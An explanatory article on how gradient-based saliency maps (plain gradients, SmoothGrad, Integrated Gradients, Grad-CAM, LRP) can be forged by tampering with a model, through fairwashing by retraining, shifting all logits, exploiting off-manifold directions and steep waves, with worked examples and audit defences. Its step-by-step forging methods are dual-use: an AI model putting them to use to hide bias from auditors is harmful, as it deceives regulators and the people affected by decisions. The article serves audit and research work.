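# Can gradient-based saliency explanations be trusted when the model may have been tampered with?

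## What saliency maps show and who could falsify them

A saliency map gives each feature of an input, such as a pixel, a word or a table column, a score that is meant to show how much it mattered to one prediction of a machine-learning model. Gradient-based maps derive these scores from the gradient, which is the rate at which the model's output changes as each feature changes slightly. People need such tools because a neural network's predictions depend on a very large set of learned numbers, called weights, and reading the weights does not explain any single prediction. Developers use the maps to debug their models, and auditors can use them to look for reliance on something a model should ignore. However, the scores come from the model itself, so a person who can change the model may be able to change the map as well.

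Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, illustrate the danger with an income-prediction system. Before such a system goes into service, regulators mainly check whether it predicts accurately and whether it treats people fairly. They can test accuracy by running the model on records that the developer kept out of its training. Fairness is harder to check because they have to find out whether the model uses race, for example, as an important factor, and a saliency map is an obvious tool for that. Suppose a lazy developer discovers such a bias in his model. Instead of removing it, he adjusts the weights until the map stops highlighting race, which barely changes the accuracy. The regulators see an accurate model and a map that shows no sign of the bias. To catch him, they would need the original model or the training data, and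 companies typically disclose neither.

The story is hypothetical, but Heo and colleagues carried out its technical part. They trained a network on the public Adult income dataset, and its saliency map put high importance on "Race" and "Sex". They then retrained the network so that its map hid both columns while its accuracy stayed essentially the same. Researchers call this deception fairwashing, which means making an unfair model look fair through its explanations.

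### What the different maps compute

A classifier first computes a raw score for each class, the logit, and a final step called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Write S_c(x) for the logit of class c on input x. The plain gradient map, as Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) define it in *SmoothGrad*, is

M_c(x) = ∂S_c(x)/∂x

with one derivative per feature. Each derivative gives the change in the class score that a tiny change in that feature would cause, relative to the size of the change.

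A small example shows what this does and does not measure. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, use a linear model that predicts a person's capital in ten years, C, from two investments:

C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂

The gradient is (1.05, 10). An extra dollar in the second investment adds ten dollars to the result, so a gradient map ranks that investment first by almost ten to one. Suppose the person put 1,000 dollars into the first investment and 50 into the second. Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the value of its feature, which gives 1,050 and 500 of the 1,550 dollars in total, so it ranks the first investment higher. Both rankings are correct, because the gradient describes how the result would change if the amounts changed a little, while gradient times input describes where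 the total came from. An auditor who wants to know whether a model "relies on" race has to decide which of these they mean.

Smilkov and colleagues point out that multiplying by the input gives every pixel with the value zero a score of zero. If zero stands for black, the map will never highlight a black ball on a white background, even when the classifier correctly recognises the ball. Likewise, if a column in a table records group membership as 0 or 1, that column scores zero for everyone coded 0, however the model uses it.

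A linear model has the same gradient for every input, but a deep network's gradient varies from one input to the next, sometimes abruptly. Smilkov and colleagues moved in small steps between two images that a person cannot tell apart. The network classified every image along the way correctly, yet the derivatives for a single pixel changed significantly. Their remedy, SmoothGrad, makes several copies of the input, adds random noise to each, and averages the copies' gradient maps. On an image classifier of the time, noise of 10 to 20 percent of the pixel range worked best, and using more than 50 copies made little visible difference. They judged the results by eye because nobody has a set of correct maps to compare with. For the same reason, an auditor cannot recognise a forged map by checking it against the correct one.

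Gradients also fail where a model's output has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays flat after that. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although x is the only thing that could have raised the output. Their alternative, Integrated Gradients, starts from a baseline input x′ that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image, and accumulates the gradients along the straight line from x′ to x:

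IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here F is the model's output, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second half. The integral is therefore ½ and the score is 2 × ½ = 1, which equals the change in the output. The scores of all features always add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property known as completeness. A manipulated model that gives the same outputs at x and x′ therefore has the same total, but that total can be split differently among the features.

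Two further methods look inside the network. Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced, is for convolutional networks, the standard image classifiers of the period. The layers of such a network produce feature maps, which are grids of numbers that record where in the image a learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM takes the gradient of the logit with respect to each feature map Aᵏ in the last convolutional layer and averages it over the grid to get one weight αₖ per feature map. The result is

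L_c = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ Aᵏ)

The ReLU keeps only the regions that raise the class's score. The map is coarse (14 by 14 cells in the networks Selvaraju and colleagues used), and software enlarges it to the size of the image for display.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the logit and distributes it backwards through the network. It divides each unit's share among the units that feed it, in proportion to their contributions, until the whole logit has reached the input features. The common ε version adds a small number to the denominator to keep the division stable.

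Of these methods, only the plain map is just the gradient of the output with respect to the input. SmoothGrad comes close. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) shows that its average is the exact gradient of a blurred version of the model, as long as the software keeps the plus and minus signs. If the software averages absolute values instead, as many implementations do to get clearer pictures, no such model exists. Integrated Gradients and gradient times input multiply gradients by something else, and Grad-CAM uses a true gradient, but at an inner layer.

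LRP is a borderline case of a gradient-based method. *Robust Explainability* (2021), a tutorial, treats LRP and its relatives as methods that do not strictly use gradients. Ancona and colleagues proved that ε-LRP equals the input times a modified gradient, in which the ratio f(z)/z replaces the derivative of each nonlinear function f. For ReLU the two are equal, so ε-LRP reduces to gradient times input in a network whose only nonlinear functions are ReLUs. Sarpong and Commey add that the equivalence fails when different layers follow different LRP rules, as they do in the composite version of LRP that Heo and colleagues attacked.

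What a forger has to do depends on whether the explanation method responds to a network's internals or only to its function. Sundararajan and colleagues call two networks functionally equivalent if they give equal outputs for every possible input, and they require an explanation method to give such networks identical maps. Gradients meet this requirement because they depend only on the function, not on how the network computes it. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) counts SmoothGrad among the methods that meet it too. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that LRP does not, while Sarpong and Commey accept that it does for the standard rules on specific families of architectures. If LRP does fail the requirement, a forger could in principle rearrange the inside of a network and get a new map without changing any output. To falsify a plain gradient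 map, the forger has to change the function somewhere, though the change can be slight and limited to inputs that no test covers.

### Where an attacker can interfere

In *SoK*, a survey of research on attacks against explanations, Noppel and Wressnegger (2024) write a model as θ = (w, A), where w is the learned weights and A is the architecture. The architecture consists of the network's layers, their sizes and their connections. They distinguish attacks by what the attacker can alter.

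An attacker with access to the input leaves the model unchanged and replaces x with a slightly different x̃, usually keeping the distance between them below a small limit so that a person does not notice. Most research on attacks against explanations has studied this case.

In model manipulation, an attacker with access to the model replaces θ with some θ̃. The attacker may have to keep the architecture and change only the weights, which gives θ̃ = (w + δ, A), or may be free to build an entirely new model. Researchers disagree about whether a fixed architecture offers real protection, partly because they disagree about how realistic the attacks are.

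An attacker who controls the whole system can alter anything between the input and the screen, including the software that draws the saliency map, so they don't need to tamper with gradients. For example, a company can keep its biased model, train several fair-looking substitutes, and report the explanation from whichever substitute's prediction is closest to the biased model's. Noppel and Wressnegger observe that such an attacker easily achieves perfect fidelity to the original predictions, because the original model still makes them.

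An auditor should therefore care a great deal about who computes the map. A regulator who accepts maps from the company is exposed to manipulation anywhere in the system. Obtaining the weights and computing the map with independent software prevents the company from substituting a false explanation, so it would have to build any deception into the weights or the architecture.

Such a model also has to get through ordinary testing. Buyers and regulators run functional tests before they put a model to use, and a model that suddenly performs badly will attract attention long before anyone looks at a map. Noppel and Wressnegger therefore require a manipulated model to satisfy at least one of two conditions. The first is accuracy within a margin ε:

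acc(θ) − acc(θ̃) ≤ ε

where acc is the share of test examples that a model labels correctly and θ is an honestly trained reference model. The manipulated model may make different mistakes from the reference, as long as it does not make many more. The other condition is agreement within a margin ε, which limits the share of inputs on which the two models choose different labels:

P[θ(x) ≠ θ̃(x)] ≤ ε

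Two models can be equally accurate and still disagree on many images. If each labels 900 of 1,000 test images correctly but their errors fall on different images, they disagree on 200. However, two models that disagree on at most 10 of the 1,000 images cannot differ in accuracy by more than one percentage point.

The conditions an attacker must meet depend on what the examiner has, but neither accuracy nor agreement with the original model limits what the saliency map can show. The regulator in the income story has never seen the original model and can measure only accuracy. A company that receives an "updated" version of a model it already uses can compare the new answers with its logs, so the attacker needs agreement as well. Noppel and Wressnegger define agreement over all possible inputs, but a tester can measure it only on a sample, and the manipulated model could give any answer on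 other inputs.

### What the attacker is after

An attack on explanations can change the prediction while preserving the saliency map, change the map while preserving the prediction, or change both.

The income developer changes the saliency map but keeps the predictions the same. Noppel and Wressnegger call this a prediction-preserving attack. When the attacker does this by altering the model, it is a prediction-preserving manipulation.

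An explanation-preserving attack changes the model's prediction but leaves the saliency map as it was, in order to disguise another attack. For example, someone might plant hidden behaviour in an image classifier that is switched on by a small pattern in the picture, called the trigger. Because the trigger decides the prediction, it should stand out in the saliency map, and an analyst might find it there. The attack prevents this by making the map look the same as it would for an untouched image.

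A dual attack makes the system give a wrong answer and makes the saliency map highlight something harmless, so that an investigation starts in the wrong place.

Attackers also differ in how much control they want over the new map. Some only need it to differ from the original, while others want the same fixed picture for every input. In between are attacks where the desired map depends on the input. For instance, the attacker may want to suppress the score in one place and leave the rest unchanged. Fairwashing best fits this last type, because a map with random scores would raise questions, while one that shows education and working hours as important and race as irrelevant looks reassuring.

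A developer could mislead an auditor with false saliency maps without intending to. Some developers add a term to the training objective that rewards maps for agreeing with human judgement, for example by highlighting the object in a photograph rather than the background. They hope the model will learn to use the object. Noppel and Wressnegger point out that this procedure closely resembles deliberate manipulation, and they leave open whether the model stops using the background or only the maps change.

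### Who is in a position to do it

The developer in the income story owns the model and can do whatever he likes with it. Other people have to get at it first. Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool*, a guide from the research institute RAND, cover the security of AI systems in general, and the guide's page on tampering, RAND's *Model Manipulation*, names four routes:

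- compromised components in the supply chain
- insiders with access to the development or deployment environment
- unauthorised access through stolen credentials, misconfigured systems or weak isolation
- tampering while engineers build, package or save the model as a file

An attacker may use these routes to alter the weights, the architecture, the configuration or the environment in which the model runs. RAND rates the difficulty as moderate and the consequences as high. The attacker needs some knowledge of how organisations develop models, but open model repositories have grown, and users often cannot verify where a model came from. Both ratings cover all model manipulation, including theft, rather than false explanations in particular.

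The RAND guide helps organisations defend their own models, so its list leaves out the developer, which has the best opportunity to falsify saliency maps when it faces an audit. Adding the developer gives four parties to compare.

| Party | What it can alter | When | What it stands to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer under audit | Weights, architecture, training data and often the software that produces the maps | At any time before the audit, and again afterwards | Approval for a model that would fail an honest check |
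| Supplier of pretrained models | Weights and architecture of the model it delivers | Before delivery | Sales of a flawed model, or hidden behaviour inside the customer's product |
| Hired training service | Weights and training procedure, and the architecture if the customer has not fixed it | During training | Payment for poor work, or hidden control over the customer's model |
| Intruder or insider | Whatever stolen credentials or job permissions open up, such as weight files, configuration or packaging | At any time, including after the audit | Sabotage, or cover for another manipulation |

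Heo and colleagues state a motive only for the developer. The motives of the other three are inferred from what each party handles, and general work on AI security supports them only in general terms. For instance, Coalition for Secure AI's *Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2026) calls for tracking where models come from and for training environments that prevent manipulation. Those recommendations make sense only if suppliers and training services are plausible threats, but they do not single out explanations as a target.

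The developer has by far the strongest position. He knows which explanation method the regulator is likely to use, can test his forgery against it as often as he wants, and has to meet only the accuracy condition. A supplier of pretrained models knows less about how the model will be used, because the customer may retrain it or explain it with a method the supplier did not prepare for. A hired training service often receives the architecture from the customer, in which case it can change only w. But its customer has less reason to be suspicious, since the delivered file has exactly the expected structure.

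A false map is rarely an intruder's goal. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) describes attackers who have moved from taking over computers to manipulating what AI systems produce, in order to slow a system down, flood its users with false alarms or make it less accurate. These aims all concern performance or predictions, so such an intruder would care about maps mainly as a way to avoid discovery. Explanation-preserving and dual attacks therefore suit intruders better than the prediction-preserving attacks that suit the developer.

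People who supply training data might also be able to falsify saliency maps. Poisoned data can change a model's predictions, but Noppel and Wressnegger regard its use against explanations as an open research question. The one approach they mention surrounds each target example with poisoned examples, which takes a lot of resources even for a few targets.

### The trained, the audited and the deployed model

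Because these parties act at different times, "the model" can refer to any of three files. The trained model is the output of training, the audited model is the one the examiner receives, and the deployed model is the one that serves users. In an honest process, all three have the same weights and architecture.

In the income example, the trained model's saliency map openly shows that it uses race, and the developer alters the model before the audit. Afterwards he can deploy either the altered version, which is about as accurate, or the original. Applicants would notice little difference, because the two versions mostly give the same predictions, but the choice matters considerably to the regulator. If the developer deploys the altered version, the regulator has a copy of the model that makes the decisions and might still find its bias by other means. If he deploys the original, the regulator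 has audited a model that isn't in use.

An intruder who acts after the audit changes only the deployed model, so comparing it with the audited file would expose the change. A supplier of pretrained models could manipulate a model before the customer's own training begins. If the manipulation survives that training, the customer's trained, audited and deployed models all contain it, and comparing the files would not reveal it.

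## Why a model's predictions do not determine its gradients

The developer in the income story can change the saliency map and keep the predictions because a prediction is the model's output at one input, while a gradient depends on how the output changes at slightly different inputs. An ordinary test on 10,000 records checks the outputs at those 10,000 points but not the slopes there. Forgers can exploit the softmax step, the way realistic data are distributed, and the fact that a tiny change in a function's values can greatly change its slope.

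### Softmax cancels a shift common to all logits

For logits S₁(x), S₂(x) and so on, softmax gives class c the probability

p_c(x) = exp(S_c(x)) / Σⱼ exp(Sⱼ(x))

If someone adds the same number t to every logit, the numerator and the denominator both grow by the factor exp(t), and the probabilities stay the same. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that t doesn't have to be a constant. It can be any function g(x) of the input, as long as every class gets the same one. The probabilities remain exactly equal for every possible input, but the gradient of each logit changes (∇ stands for the list of derivatives with respect to all features):

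∇S̃_c(x) = ∇S_c(x) + ∇g(x)

Suppose a model predicts high or low income from race, education and working hours, and has these logits:

S_high = 3·race + education
S_low = 0

The forger adds g = 2·hours − 3·race to both:

S̃_high = education + 2·hours
S̃_low = 2·hours − 3·race

With two classes, the probabilities depend only on the difference between the logits, which is still 3·race + education. But in the map for "high", race now scores zero and working hours score 2, although working hours have no effect on the prediction.

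Race has moved to the map for "low", so an examiner who looked at both maps would find it. But many examiners will only ask about the class that the model predicts. A forger can exploit this by picking any function T(x) with the gradients he wants and adding g(x) = T(x) − maxⱼ Sⱼ(x) to every logit. The winning logit then equals T(x) for every input, so its map is the gradient of T no matter how the model reaches its decisions. The differences between logits still stay the same, because every logit shifts by the same amount.

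Lerma and Lucas (2023) demonstrated the effect on VGG19, an older convolutional image classifier, in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*. They added up the activations in the top left cell of all feature maps in the last pooling layer, multiplied the sum by 10, and added the result to every logit. With the original network, Grad-CAM located a soccer ball in one photograph and a dog in another. For the class "maze", it highlighted the lines on the grass in the soccer photograph. With the altered network, it highlighted the top left corner in all three cases.

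The demonstration used only two photographs, but the algebra guarantees that the predictions stay the same, so a forger would not have to test this. Lerma and Lucas made the shift without retraining the model, and they show that later training would not remove it, because the shift does not affect the loss (the measure of error that training reduces). They added a connection that VGG19 does not normally have, although a forger can produce some shifts by changing only the weights of the last layer. The same algebra holds for any model that ends in a softmax, including today's language models, but their demonstration covers only VGG19.

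Examiners can avoid this problem by explaining something other than a logit. Srinivas and Fleuret give the gradient of the loss for class c as

∇ℓ_c = −∇S_c + Σⱼ pⱼ ∇Sⱼ

The shift contributes −∇g through the first term and, because the probabilities add up to 1, +∇g through the second, so it cancels. It also cancels in the gradient of a probability. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) shows that, before the final ReLU, the Grad-CAM map for a class's probability is a weighted sum of the differences between that class's logit map and those of the other classes. A shift common to all the logits cancels in each difference.

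Probabilities also have a drawback, because their gradients shrink when the model is confident. Each difference between logit gradients has the weight p_c·p_k, and for a prediction with 99.9 percent confidence these weights add up to about 0.001. In *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, Lerma and Lucas (2023) therefore see a case for logits in Grad-CAM, which takes the gradient at a single point. They generally favour probabilities, especially for methods such as Integrated Gradients that collect gradients along a path. They also suggest the logarithm of the probability, which is the loss with its sign reversed. However, Srinivas and Fleuret warn that the loss gradient of a confident prediction is also close to zero, so random effects left over from training can dominate it.

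According to *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, most CAM methods use logits. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) says that current methods often don't clearly distinguish between using logits and using probabilities. An auditor who receives a finished map may not know which quantity it explains, and therefore whether a shift in the logits could have falsified it.

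Given this freedom, it is surprising that the logit gradients of ordinary networks look sensible. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that exp(S_c(x)) acts as a rough, unscaled estimate of how common the input x is within class c. Shifting all the logits equally changes this estimate but not the classification. To test the idea, the researchers used an 18-layer network that sorts small photographs into 100 classes. When they trained it to make the estimate fit real data better, its gradients became better at identifying unimportant pixels, and training it in the opposite direction made them worse. The comparison is imperfect because accuracy also fell, from 78.0 percent to 72.2 percent with the first kind of training and 74.9 percent with the second. If Srinivas and Fleuret are right, a clear logit map partly shows what is typical of a class, even when nobody has tampered with the model.

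### Realistic data fill few directions

A forger can also change a model's gradients at all realistic inputs while keeping the logits there exactly the same. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev et al., 2020) illustrates this with a bank that decides on loans using logistic regression, a simple model whose logit is a weighted sum of the features. The features are gender (1 for men, −1 for women), with a weight of 0.9, and income (scaled to between 0 and 1), with a weight of 0.1. The model discriminates severely against women, and the gradient of its logit, (0.9, 0.1), makes that obvious.

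The bank then adds a column for taxes. In the example everyone pays 40 percent of their income, so every real applicant satisfies

0.4 × income − tax = 0

The bank can add any multiple of the left-hand side to the logit without affecting a real applicant. With a multiple of 1,000, the weights become

(0.9, 0.1, 0) + 1000 × (0, 0.4, −1) = (0.9, 400.1, −1000)

Consider a woman with an income of 0.5, who has paid 0.2 in tax:

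| Feature | Her value | Original weight | Weight × value | New weight | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | −1 | 0.9 | −0.9 | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| Income | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 400.1 | 200.05 |
| Tax | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | −1000 | −200 |
| Logit (total) | | | −0.85 | | −0.85 |

Both models give her a 30 percent probability of getting the loan, and both give a man with the same income 72 percent. But gender's share of the gradient, computed from the absolute values of the derivatives, has dropped from 90 percent to less than 0.1 percent.

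The derivative for gender is still 0.9. The bank only made the other two derivatives so large that gender vanishes when Anders and colleagues rescale the map to a fixed total. An auditor who read the raw derivative for gender would still see the problem. The bank cannot reduce that derivative in the same way, because men and women apply at the same incomes, so a weighted sum that treats them differently must have a weight on gender. With a more flexible model, the bank could reduce it. Gender only takes the values −1 and 1, so the function could be flat around both values and rise between them, where there are no applicants.

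The large multiple also makes the model sensitive to small errors in the tax figure. If the woman's record shows 0.19 in tax instead of 0.2, her logit rises by 10 and she is almost certain to get the loan. A multiple of 10 would be safer for the bank, but gender would then make up 6 percent of the gradient. The tax relation holds exactly for the synthetic applicants that Anders and colleagues used, but it would hold only approximately in real records.

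Each exact linear relation between columns gives a forger another free direction of this kind. The relations between features in photographs are more complicated. Almost any random setting of the pixels looks like static, so real photographs must occupy a small part of the space of all possible images. Researchers often assume that realistic inputs lie on a data manifold, a possibly curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. If the surface has d dimensions and the input has D features, there are D − d independent directions that lead away from the data.

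Anders and colleagues prove a general version of the bank's method under this assumption. Let F(x) be the output that the map explains, with derivatives that stay below some limit, and let h(x) be the map that the forger wants. They prove that another function F̃ exists which satisfies both of the following at every point x on the data manifold:

F̃(x) = F(x)

(1/D) Σᵢ (∂F̃(x)/∂xᵢ − hᵢ(x))² ≤ d/D

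The two functions agree on all realistic data, so their training and test results are the same. The mean squared difference between the false map and the desired one is at most d/D, with all scores between −0.5 and 0.5.

The proof starts with a small patch of the surface. Choose coordinates u₁ to u_d that run along the surface, and coordinates v₁ to v_(D−d) that lead away from it and equal zero on it. Then define

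F̃(u, v) = F(u, 0) + Σⱼ tⱼ(u)·vⱼ

where tⱼ is the slope that the forger wants in direction j. Every vⱼ is zero on the surface, so the sum vanishes there and F̃ equals F. The derivative with respect to vⱼ is tⱼ, as desired. In the bank example, 0.4 × income − tax plays the part of v. A curved surface may need many patches, and the proof blends them using smooth weights that always add up to 1. Since all patches have the same values on the surface, blending them does not disturb the values or the slopes there.

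The error bound comes from the slopes that the forger cannot choose. If two functions are equal everywhere along a surface, their slopes along it are equal too, so the forger must keep d of the original slopes. On the chosen scale, each of these adds a squared error of at most 1, and the other D − d add nothing. The average squared error over D features is therefore at most d/D. The same fact motivates the defence that Anders and colleagues propose, which keeps only the part of the gradient that runs along the data.

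This bound alone doesn't guarantee a convincing forgery for Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures with 784 pixels each. Anders and colleagues used 30 dimensions to approximate the data around each picture. Taking d as 30 gives a bound of about 0.04, which allows a typical error of 0.2 per pixel. A blank map differs by less than that from a target map with a tenth of its pixels at 0.5 and the rest at zero. The better evidence that convincing forgeries are possible comes from experiments in which Anders and colleagues retrained image classifiers until their maps closely resembled a chosen picture.

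The theorem covers plain gradients, gradient times input and, in networks with ReLUs, ε-LRP. It does not cover Integrated Gradients.

### A function can be small and steep

The bank relied on a relation that all real applicants satisfy. Srinivas and Fleuret describe a way to change gradients without such a relation, by adding a wave, ε·sin(mx), to the loss. The wave never changes the loss by more than ε, but its slope, ε·m·cos(mx), can be as large as ε·m, so a larger m makes the wave steeper without making it higher. For example, 0.01·sin(1000x) never exceeds 0.01 but has slopes of up to 10. This method can also falsify the gradients of losses and probabilities, which shifting all the logits equally cannot do.

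An attacker who adds 0.01·sin(1000x) to the model's output for each feature x would mostly add noise to the saliency map, not forge a chosen one, because the wave's slope changes sign about every 0.003 units. Digital images give the attacker more control because a standard pixel has only 256 possible values, spaced 1/255 apart on a scale from 0 to 1. If the 1000 is replaced with 2π × 255, or about 1,602, the wave is zero at every one of these values and has its maximum slope, about 16, there. Adding it would raise the pixel's derivative by about 16 without changing the output for any standard image.

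It is less clear that a real network could contain such a wave. A ReLU network computes a function made of linear pieces, and it would need around 500 of them for one pixel. SmoothGrad also weakens the effect considerably, because noise of 10 percent of the pixel range spreads its copies of the input over many rises and falls, whose slopes mostly cancel. If the wave has slopes of up to 10, averaging over 50 copies would typically leave an error of about 1.

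A forger can combine the wave with the bank's method. Instead of adding 1,000 times the tax relation, the bank adds

0.01 · sin(100,000 × (0.4 × income − tax))

For real applicants, the gradient is again (0.9, 400.1, −1000), but the logit now never changes by more than 0.01 for anyone, including an invented applicant whose tax doesn't match their income. An auditor who looked for strange outputs on unrealistic records would therefore find none. However, this version requires extremely accurate data, because an error of 0.00002 in the tax figure is enough to reverse the sign of the false slopes.

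### How far Integrated Gradients resists

Integrated Gradients is harder to mislead with a small wave because of its completeness property, which makes the scores add up to a difference in outputs. It also has a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call linearity: the scores for a sum of two functions are the sums of their scores. If a forger adds a function δ to the model, the scores of all features together can therefore change only by

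Σᵢ IGᵢ(δ) = δ(x) − δ(x′)

where x′ is the baseline. When δ always stays between −0.01 and 0.01, this is at most 0.02. The wave 0.01·sin(1000x) depends on a single feature, so it can change only that feature's score, and by no more than 0.02. The plain gradient can change by 10, because it depends on the slope at one point, whereas rises and falls cancel along the path.

The protection applies only to the total, so individual scores can still be large if they cancel. In a linear model with a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients gives the same scores as gradient times input, so the table above also shows the Integrated Gradients scores for the bank. The altered model's scores are −0.9, 200.05 and −200. They add up to −0.85, as completeness requires, but gender is barely visible on the map. The wave version of the bank's method gives the same scores, because the tax relation holds along the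 whole line from the baseline to a real applicant.

Salek and Enguehard (2025), in *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks*, compare completeness to a ledger that balances but may contain hidden offsetting transactions. They propose that the absolute values of the scores should add up to the absolute change in output:

Σᵢ |Aᵢ(x)| = |F(x) − F(x′)|

where Aᵢ is the score of feature i. For the woman in the example, the left side is about 401 and the right side is 0.85. A gap of this size should make an auditor suspicious, though it doesn't prove tampering, since Salek and Enguehard found that scores also cancel in a model that nobody had manipulated. They recommend replacing the straight line with a path that avoids steep regions. That would not help with the bank's linear model, because every path gives a score equal to the weight times the change in the feature.

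*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) covers attribution methods that are complete and linear in the paper's sense, such as Integrated Gradients. It shows that if you fix how a model responds to one feature near an input, a rich enough class of models contains one with that local behaviour and any attribution score you choose. This is possible because the score also depends on what the model does between the baseline and the input, which may be far from the behaviour the user is asking about. The theorem doesn't require the models to agree on other realistic inputs, so it does not by itself describe a manipulation that preserves predictions. But if the baseline is a black image, the straight line from it to a photograph runs through darkened copies of the photograph. A test set may contain few of those, so it could miss changes to the model's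 behaviour there.

Their experiments suggest that this also matters for models that haven't been tampered with. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested whether saliency methods could tell, for instance, if raising a feature would raise the output. Integrated Gradients did little better than random guessing. Plain gradients could do better on simple tabular data, but no method they tried did well on images.

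The baseline can also change a map when the model's behaviour is the same. In *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) trained a network on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, then subtracted 1 from every pixel and adjusted the constants in the first layer to compensate. The outputs and gradients for corresponding pictures stayed the same, but Integrated Gradients with an all-zero baseline gave a different map because zero now meant white instead of black. A black baseline fixed this but failed when they shifted the pixels by a chequered pattern, which then showed up in the map. Someone who controls how the system encodes its inputs can therefore influence the map unless the auditor adjusts the baseline to match.

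### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem of Anders and colleagues depends on the manifold hypothesis, which is plausible for images but harder to justify for some tabular data. If the columns vary independently, d equals D and the bound is 1, which guarantees nothing. The theorem also requires the two functions to agree only on the manifold. Real inputs contain measurement errors and noise that push them slightly off the manifold, and the bank example shows that a steep false slope can turn a small error into a different decision.

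The theorem also proves only that a suitable function exists, not that a network with a given architecture can compute it or that training would find the right weights. Bilodeau and colleagues cite results that a large enough ReLU network can reproduce any piecewise linear function with finitely many pieces. These results help a forger who can choose the network's size, but they don't show what he can do with an architecture someone else has fixed.

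Every method in this section must change the function near x to change its gradient at x, because functions that are equal throughout a small region have equal gradients there. This is true even of a shift common to all logits. Such a shift never changes the probabilities, but it does change the logits, and the false map explains a logit.

An auditor who has both models can look for these changes. If she raises the woman's tax from 0.2 to 0.201 and leaves her income alone, the original logit stays at −0.85 and the altered one falls to −1.85. If she has only the altered model, she can still check whether small changes to the input have the effects that the map predicts. They will, because the map correctly describes the altered function. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that gradients are reliable for this purpose when the changes are small enough. The test would confirm that tax has an enormous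 effect when income stays fixed, but a real applicant's tax never changes while her income stays fixed.

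## Retraining the weights to change the map

A year before Anders and colleagues published their theorem, Heo and colleagues had already shown a practical way to find weights that produce false maps. They took existing image classifiers and trained them a little further, with a second goal added to the usual one:

L(w) = L_C(w) + λ·L_F(w)

L_C is the ordinary classification loss, which is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. L_F is a penalty that measures how far the network's saliency maps are from what the forger wants, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. In ordinary training, the software calculates how the loss changes with each weight and adjusts the weights to reduce it. Saliency maps also depend on the weights, so the software can reduce both terms together in the same way.

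Retraining the weights to change the map takes a trained network, training data and modest hardware. Heo and colleagues downloaded their networks from a public library and retrained them on consumer graphics cards (GTX 1080 Ti).

### Four penalties

Heo and colleagues tried four versions of L_F. In the formulas below, h_c(w) is the map for class c when the network has weights w, w₀ stands for the original weights, and d is the number of scores in the map.

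The location penalty pulls every map towards the same fixed picture m:

(1/d)·‖h(w) − m‖²

This is the mean squared difference between the two. The picture m is 1 where the forger wants high scores and 0 elsewhere. Heo and colleagues used a frame around the edge of the image, one seventh of its width on each side, so that the network would seem to rely on the borders rather than the object.

The top-k penalty takes the pixels that scored in the top k percent of the original map and adds up their absolute scores in the new map. Training therefore pushes those scores towards zero, which hides the original evidence but does not let the forger choose what replaces it.

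The centre-of-mass penalty is based on the average position in the map, weighted by the scores. The penalty falls as the network moves that point away from its original position.

All three produce uninformative maps, which Heo and colleagues call passive fooling. What they call active fooling produces a specific false map by swapping the explanations of two classes, a and b:

(1/2d)·(‖h_a(w) − h_b(w₀)‖² + ‖h_b(w) − h_a(w₀)‖²)

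In their experiment, a was "African elephant" and b was "firetruck". If the swap works, the map meant to explain "elephant" highlights the firetruck. They made 1,300 composite images with both objects in varying positions. They used 1,100 for the penalty and kept 200 for testing. They still computed the classification loss on the ordinary training images, and they describe this as the key to keeping the accuracy.

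### What counts as a success

The experiments used three convolutional networks (VGG19, ResNet50 and DenseNet121) and ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The penalty contained either Grad-CAM or LRP. Heo and colleagues stopped LRP at the last convolutional layer or block because they found its map there easier to manipulate than the map of the input pixels. With four penalties and two explanation methods for each of the three networks, they produced 24 manipulated models.

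They measured the result with a fooling success rate, which is the share of test images on which the new map passes a threshold:

- for the location penalty, a mean squared difference from the frame of at most 0.2
- for the top-k penalty, a remaining penalty of at most 0.3
- for the centre-of-mass penalty, a shift of at least a tenth of the image's diagonal
- for the class swap, a gap of at least 0.5 between two rank correlations

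A rank correlation compares how two maps rank the pixels, on a scale from −1 to 1. The new elephant map's correlation with the old fire engine map has to be at least 0.5 higher than its correlation with the old elephant map.

Heo and colleagues set these thresholds by looking at maps from successive stages of the retraining and judging when the manipulation seemed to have worked. The location threshold is fairly strict. The frame covers 24/49 of the image, so a map with the same score everywhere differs from it by at least 0.25 and fails. The centre-of-mass threshold is easier to pass. In a 224 × 224 pixel image, moving the centre of mass 16 pixels right and 16 pixels down is enough. Success rates for different penalties therefore aren't directly comparable, and other thresholds would have given different rates.

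The table gives success rates, in percent, for the explanation method used in the penalty. Brackets give the drop in top-1 accuracy, in percentage points. For the class swap, the two rates are for "elephant" and "firetruck".

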